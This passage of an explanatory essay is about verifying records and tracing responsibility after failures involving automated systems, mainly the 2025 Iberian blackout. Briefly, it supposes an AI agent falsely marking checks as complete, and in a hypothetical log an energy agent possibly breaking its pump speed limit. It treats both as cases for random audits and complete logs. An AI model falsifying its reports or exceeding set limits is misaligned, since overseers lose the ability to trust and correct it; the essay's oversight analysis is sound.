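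The company might reply that it has since installed a scrubber, which uses limestone to remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust and produces gypsum. This claim can be checked in the same way. Every 64 kilograms of sulphur dioxide removed should produce 172 kilograms of gypsum, so the missing 70 kilograms an hour should produce about 188 kilograms, or 4.5 tonnes a day. That gypsum has to be stored on the site or taken away by lorry. To support a false claim, the company would need false records from its coal supplier, its laboratory and its haulier.

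Small frauds can still get through. A company that understated its emissions by 15 kilograms an hour would stay within the margin of error and hide about 130 tonnes over a year of continuous running. Averaging many hours reduces random errors, but it does not help if the sulphur figure is always wrong in the same direction.

### Second sensors and surprise visits

A second sensor is most useful when its owner would be harmed by a false reading. The frozen-food factory's neighbour could put its own level sensor in the cooling tank and connect it to its own alarm. It would have a strong reason to test that sensor, whereas nobody had kept the second device at the Buncefield depot in working order. The two companies would need to agree beforehand what to do when the sensors differ. For a tank that must not run dry, the safe rule is to trust the lower reading until somebody has checked the tank.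 The drawbacks are that the factory has to let outsiders onto its site and may reveal how much it produces.

Surprise inspection also depends on an outsider, but only from time to time. If staff tamper with a monitor on a fraction *q* of days, and inspectors arrive on *n* days chosen at random, the chance of catching them at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If tampering happens on one day in ten, a single unannounced visit has a 10 per cent chance of catching it, and 12 visits have a 72 per cent chance of catching it at least once. These figures assume that staff cannot undo the tampering while the inspector waits at the gate. Announced visits are much less effective because staff can prepare for them, much as Volkswagen's software cut emissions when it detected that a car was being tested on rollers.

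The formula also works for an AI agent's records. If 2 per cent of the checks it marks as complete are false, a technician who repeats 100 of them has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. The plant should draw the sample at random after the agent has finished, so that the agent cannot predict which checks the technician will repeat.

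## Can responsibility be traced after a chain of machines fails?

A technician who repeats a sample of an agent's checks may find a false record, but somebody still has to decide who is responsible for it. People disagree about how much that decision should depend on the records. Some want machines to log every decision, so that investigators can trace a failure back to the step that went wrong and the person behind it. Others want the company that runs the machine to pay whatever the log contains, because they think an injured worker should not have to wait while experts argue about the log.

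The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal is a good test of whether responsibility can be traced, since few industrial failures have left so much data or so many companies to blame. But some doubts about tracing would remain even if the data were complete.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it. The maker of a conventional machine usually meets both conditions, because the machine follows its design. But a learning machine keeps changing with experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that holding either responsible would be unjust. He argues that society must then either stop using such machines, which he thinks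 is unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

The unpredictability of industrial machines excuses their operators less than it first appears, because operators can guard against a kind of harm without predicting each instance. Quarry operators cannot predict where each stone will land after a blast, but they know stones will fly, so they clear the area. The plant manager at the frozen-food factory cannot know which pump speed the energy agent will set on a given afternoon, but can expect some bad settings and fit a float switch. A responsibility gap remains only for kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected.

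Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, tries to close even that gap. In one invented case, a care home uses a robot to help residents stand up. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower roars outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Porter accepts that nobody had the usual control or knowledge at that moment, but traces responsibility back to the earlier decision to delegate the lifting to a robot. That makes the manager who put the robot to work responsible, along with the people who designed and approved it for the job.

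Porter separates having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it. The manager and the designers have to answer for the injury in any case. They deserve blame if they were negligent, if they considered only the size and likelihood of the risk and left out moral values, or if the robot's purpose did not justify the risk. A factory that risked its neighbour's frozen stock to earn a small demand response payment might well fail this strict standard, even if everyone had followed procedure.

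If one robot fails in one building, responsibility can be traced to whoever chose to deploy it. In the pump's chain, the grid operator, the aggregator and the factory each chose their own software without anyone choosing the combination.

Even a single deployment may not result from one decision. Joshi and colleagues describe agents in financial services that began as advisers. Their companies gradually relaxed the confirmation requirements until the agents were acting with high-risk authority under rules written for a cautious pilot. A source they quote says that "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". A company can prevent this by treating every extension of an agent's authority as a new deployment that a particular manager must sign.

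### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is at the top ignores how little that person may have known, and blaming the whole organisation excuses individuals who could have acted differently. Thompson would judge each person by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse.

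He also denies that responsibility is a fixed quantity, so one person's fault does not reduce anyone else's. At the factory, an investigator could fully blame both the contractor who never tested the level sensor and the manager who relied on it alone. Damages, however, are a fixed sum that a court may have to divide, so even a fair division is a poor guide to how badly each person behaved.

### The nearest person

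A third worry is that investigators will hold the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, Elish argues, the human operator of a complex automated system takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the system.

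One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but the control room light suggested that the valve had closed, because the light depended on the command to close rather than the valve's actual position. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez was partly at fault, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person to watch the road, and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. A log of the last minute before the crash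 would show her inattention but not Uber's earlier choices.

Investigators can trace blame further back when they look for earlier decisions. After the mid-air collision over Überlingen, the controller who gave the late order was the obvious person to blame, and in 2004 a bereaved father killed him. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company, including three managers. The convictions were possible partly because the inquiry had documented that night's staffing and maintenance work as well as the controller's words.

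### What each side said about the blackout

The expert panel traced the Iberian blackout to a cascade of disconnections caused by high voltage. Four engineers who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* largely accepted the panel's data and methods, though some noted that a few records did not exist. One, Álvaro de la Puente, warned against reading the panel's report as a legal finding. The companies involved now argue mainly about who should have prevented the cascade.

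Beatriz Corredor, president of Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that there would have been no blackout if power stations had met their duties to control voltage (transcript, Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). She added that as many as nine plants had disconnected while the voltage was within the permitted range. Her staff also could not monitor rooftop solar systems or the lines that collect power from renewable plants.

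A month earlier Mario Ruiz-Tagle, the chief executive of Iberdrola España, had blamed the operator, Red Eléctrica. He told the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) that it had failed to react to warnings that morning, should have scheduled more conventional power stations, and had then made matters worse with its countermeasures. He said the equipment had disconnected once the voltage passed 440 kV, and that this had saved it from destruction.

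Measurements can settle part of this dispute. The transformer near Granada tripped while its grid side was well below 440 kV, so Ruiz-Tagle's account cannot be true of every disconnection. Nobody disputes that the plant at San Roque had declared a gas-fired unit unavailable and that the operator did not replace it. Corredor replied that one more unit would not have prevented the blackout while others were neglecting their duties. A critic could answer that a prudent operator allows for some neglect. Measurements cannot settle that disagreement, because it depends on how large a margin the operator owed the public.

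After the blackout, Spain's National Security Council ordered an inquiry, and the Spanish government published the report. When the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, presented it in June 2025, she blamed the operator for scheduling too little voltage control and power stations for failing to provide the control required of them. Her account is hard to reconcile with Corredor's claim that every official report had ruled out scheduling as a cause.

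Three solar and renewable energy associations offered a different defence in a joint statement carried by Strategic Energy's *ENTSO-E factual report on the Iberian blackout* (2025), saying that the law had not allowed their plants to help control voltage. If so, a solar plant could have contributed to the blackout without being at fault.

The data on compliance were also too coarse. Under the old rule, a conventional plant complied if it met its reactive power target in at least 75 per cent of hourly samples. Several plants failed even this test, according to Science Media Centre Spain. But a plant could have passed it while contributing nothing during the critical ninety seconds.

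### More than a hundred cases

In March 2026, Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, recommended regular inspections of protection equipment and a precise division of responsibilities where several producers share a grid connection (CNMC, 2026). In April it opened disciplinary cases against Red Eléctrica and over 19 power plants, as Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports. It suspected Red Eléctrica of a very serious infringement for failing in its duties as operator, to the detriment of the system. The allegations about the plants were less serious because the CNMC did not think these breaches had put the supply at risk. Ten days later, it opened a case against Iberdrola for an alleged very serious infringement in its management of nuclear output, according to Ara's *New disciplinary file for "very serious" offense against Iberdrola* (2026).

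By June there were more than 100 cases. Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the possible fines at €558 million.

These cases may not establish who caused the blackout. In a statement that April, the CNMC (2026) said that the alleged breaches do not in themselves mean that any company caused it, and that some took place on other days. The CNMC could therefore fine a plant for poor voltage control without deciding whether this had any effect on 28 April.

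Nineteen months after the blackout, the CNMC has calculated its first proposed fines, all for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The maximum fine is €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). The regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). The longest cases may take 18 months, so Red Eléctrica's could run until October 2027.

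Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports that in November the CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for its work in 2025 by 84 per cent, citing forecasting errors and heavy use of gas to stabilise the grid. Red Eléctrica has kept more gas plants running as a precaution since the blackout, so it lost the money partly because of the cost of taking more care. It also faces a penalty case over the care it took before the blackout.

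In October the European Commission opened a case against Spain for failing to update its blackout response plan by the January deadline, according to RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026).

Compensation claims are proceeding separately in court. Irigoyen (2026), in *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million*, reports that Repsol sued its three electricity suppliers in October over losses at its refineries and named the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, as jointly liable. Repsol could sue under its supply contracts without first proving which relay tripped too early. But the suppliers will presumably blame the operator, so the trial may reopen the argument about cause. Repsol is also on the other side of the dispute, because it owns a plant in one of the CNMC's cases.

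Many insurers sued before the first anniversary because they feared their claims would lapse. The panel's final report had come out less than six weeks earlier, so they had little time to use it in choosing whom to sue.

Detailed data showed most of the technical cause in Spain, but not who was at fault. Better recordings would have explained some of the early trips without settling the argument about San Roque.

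### What a usable record contains

A record from several machines is useful only if their clocks agree. After the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, investigators struggled to put events in order because many recorders were not synchronised. American rules now require covered recorders to be within two milliseconds of standard time. In Spain, some trips came only a second or two apart, so a recorder three seconds slow could have made a later trip look like the cause of an earlier one.

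Each AI system also needs its own identity, including its software version. If the energy agent, its replacement and a visiting technician all use one account called "admin", no one can tell from the log which of them slowed the pump. The way a company is organised may also make responsibility hard to trace. Joshi and colleagues describe firms where one team owns the model, another the infrastructure and a third the policy, and no team can reconstruct who authorised an action.

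A command to run the pump at 40 per cent is sensible if the agent received a reading of half full and reckless if the reading was nearly empty, so the log should store the reading as the agent received it along with the command. It should also store a separate measurement of what the pump then did. At Three Mile Island, a display of the valve's actual position would have shown that the indicator light was misleading.

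Finally, the record must include the limits in force and who set them, or investigators will be able to trace a failure only to the person nearest it. The audit record in AgenticRei, the policy system that Joshi and colleagues built, comes close. It stores the rule that decided each request, the issuers of any credentials, and a digital fingerprint of the whole rule set at the time. But it stores only the names of the facts behind a decision, not their values, so in a factory it might show that a decision depended on a tank's level without showing the level itself. The file is also not tamper-evident, so someone with enough access might alter it unnoticed.

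Storage is cheap. A pump that produced 500 bytes of records every second would fill about 16 gigabytes a year. Deleting the records too early is the bigger danger. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping them may be too short, since the CNMC opened its first penalty cases almost a year after the blackout.

### A log with one line missing

Suppose that on another hot day the grid operator asks for a three-hour cut in power use, and the factory's neighbour loses its cooling water again. This time the level sensor works. The plant manager remembers setting the pump's minimum speed at 40 per cent in the spring. The agent, not the controller, is supposed to keep the pump at or above that minimum.

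| Time | Recorded by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 13:59:40 | Level sensor | Tank 60 per cent full |
| 14:00:02 | Energy agent, version 4.2 | Received level of 60 per cent; ordered pump to 25 per cent speed |
| 14:00:03 | Pump controller | Accepted order; motor running at 25 per cent |
| 16:40:10 | Level sensor | Tank 20 per cent full |
| 17:05:31 | Neighbour's alarm | Cooling water below the agreed minimum |

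All five log entries are accurate, but none records the minimum speed in force at two o'clock. The entries are consistent with the agent breaking a minimum that was still 40 per cent, but also with it obeying a minimum that somebody had lowered to 20 per cent.

If the agent broke its limit, the factory should take it off the pump and warn the supplier, because version 4.2 may also be breaking its limit at other plants. If somebody changed the limit, replacing the agent would not fix the problem, and the factory should find out who can change limits and why this person changed this one. The neighbour can claim under its contract in either case.

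Suppose an engineer then finds the missing entry, "13:59:58, minimum speed changed to 20 per cent, user: admin". This would help clear the agent only if the recorded time is right. If the computer that recorded the change runs ten seconds slow, the change came at 14:00:08, after the order. Somebody may even have lowered the limit to make the agent's order look permitted. And since several people share the "admin" account, the factory still would not know whom to ask.

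### What tracing is for

Much of the disagreement between the two camps disappears once they specify what they want to achieve by tracing a failure.

| Purpose | What somebody must identify | Is a named individual necessary? | Spain after the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | The faulty part, setting or rule | No, but somebody needs authority to change it | New voltage procedure in June 2025 |
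| Learning | The sequence of events and the conditions behind it | No, and naming people may discourage honest reports | Panel's and CNMC's reports in March 2026 |
| Compensation | A company or insurer that has to pay | Usually not | Lawsuits at an early stage |
| Punishment | Who broke which duty | Yes, to punish a person; a company's name is enough for a fine | First minor fines proposed in December 2026 |

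Holding the company liable regardless of who was at fault makes sense for compensation, because the factory's neighbour needs somebody solvent to pay for the stock, whoever typed in the limit. But payment does not identify the fault, and an insurer may cover the loss and leave version 4.2 running everywhere else.

Repair can also begin before anyone agrees on fault. Spain changed its voltage procedure just over six weeks after the blackout, although putting it fully into practice took much longer. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, describes the CNMC's inspection of how power came back. The regulator found that the recovery was swift and effective, but that some power stations in the recovery plans were unavailable when the operator needed them and that nobody had ever tested the whole process. Red Eléctrica can fix both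 problems without a ruling on who caused the blackout.

Punishing an individual requires the most from a record, which has to show what she knew, what she had the authority to do and whether she had time to do it. A shift manager who approved a slowdown because her screen showed a half-full tank should not lose her job over it, but dismissal may be fair for one who lowered the limit to earn a payment after a warning about the neighbour's stock.

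Using accident records to punish people can also make it harder to learn from the accident. Under international rules, air accident investigations aim only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame, partly so that crews will speak openly. A factory could similarly give safety investigators the full log with the names removed, and release the names only if a court or disciplinary hearing needs them.

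That protection should not extend to companies that keep no log. Missing recordings, like those in Spain, make a breach much harder to prove. A grid regulator could treat missing data much as the American emissions rules do, and presume that a plant disconnected too early unless its owner produces a recording that shows otherwise.
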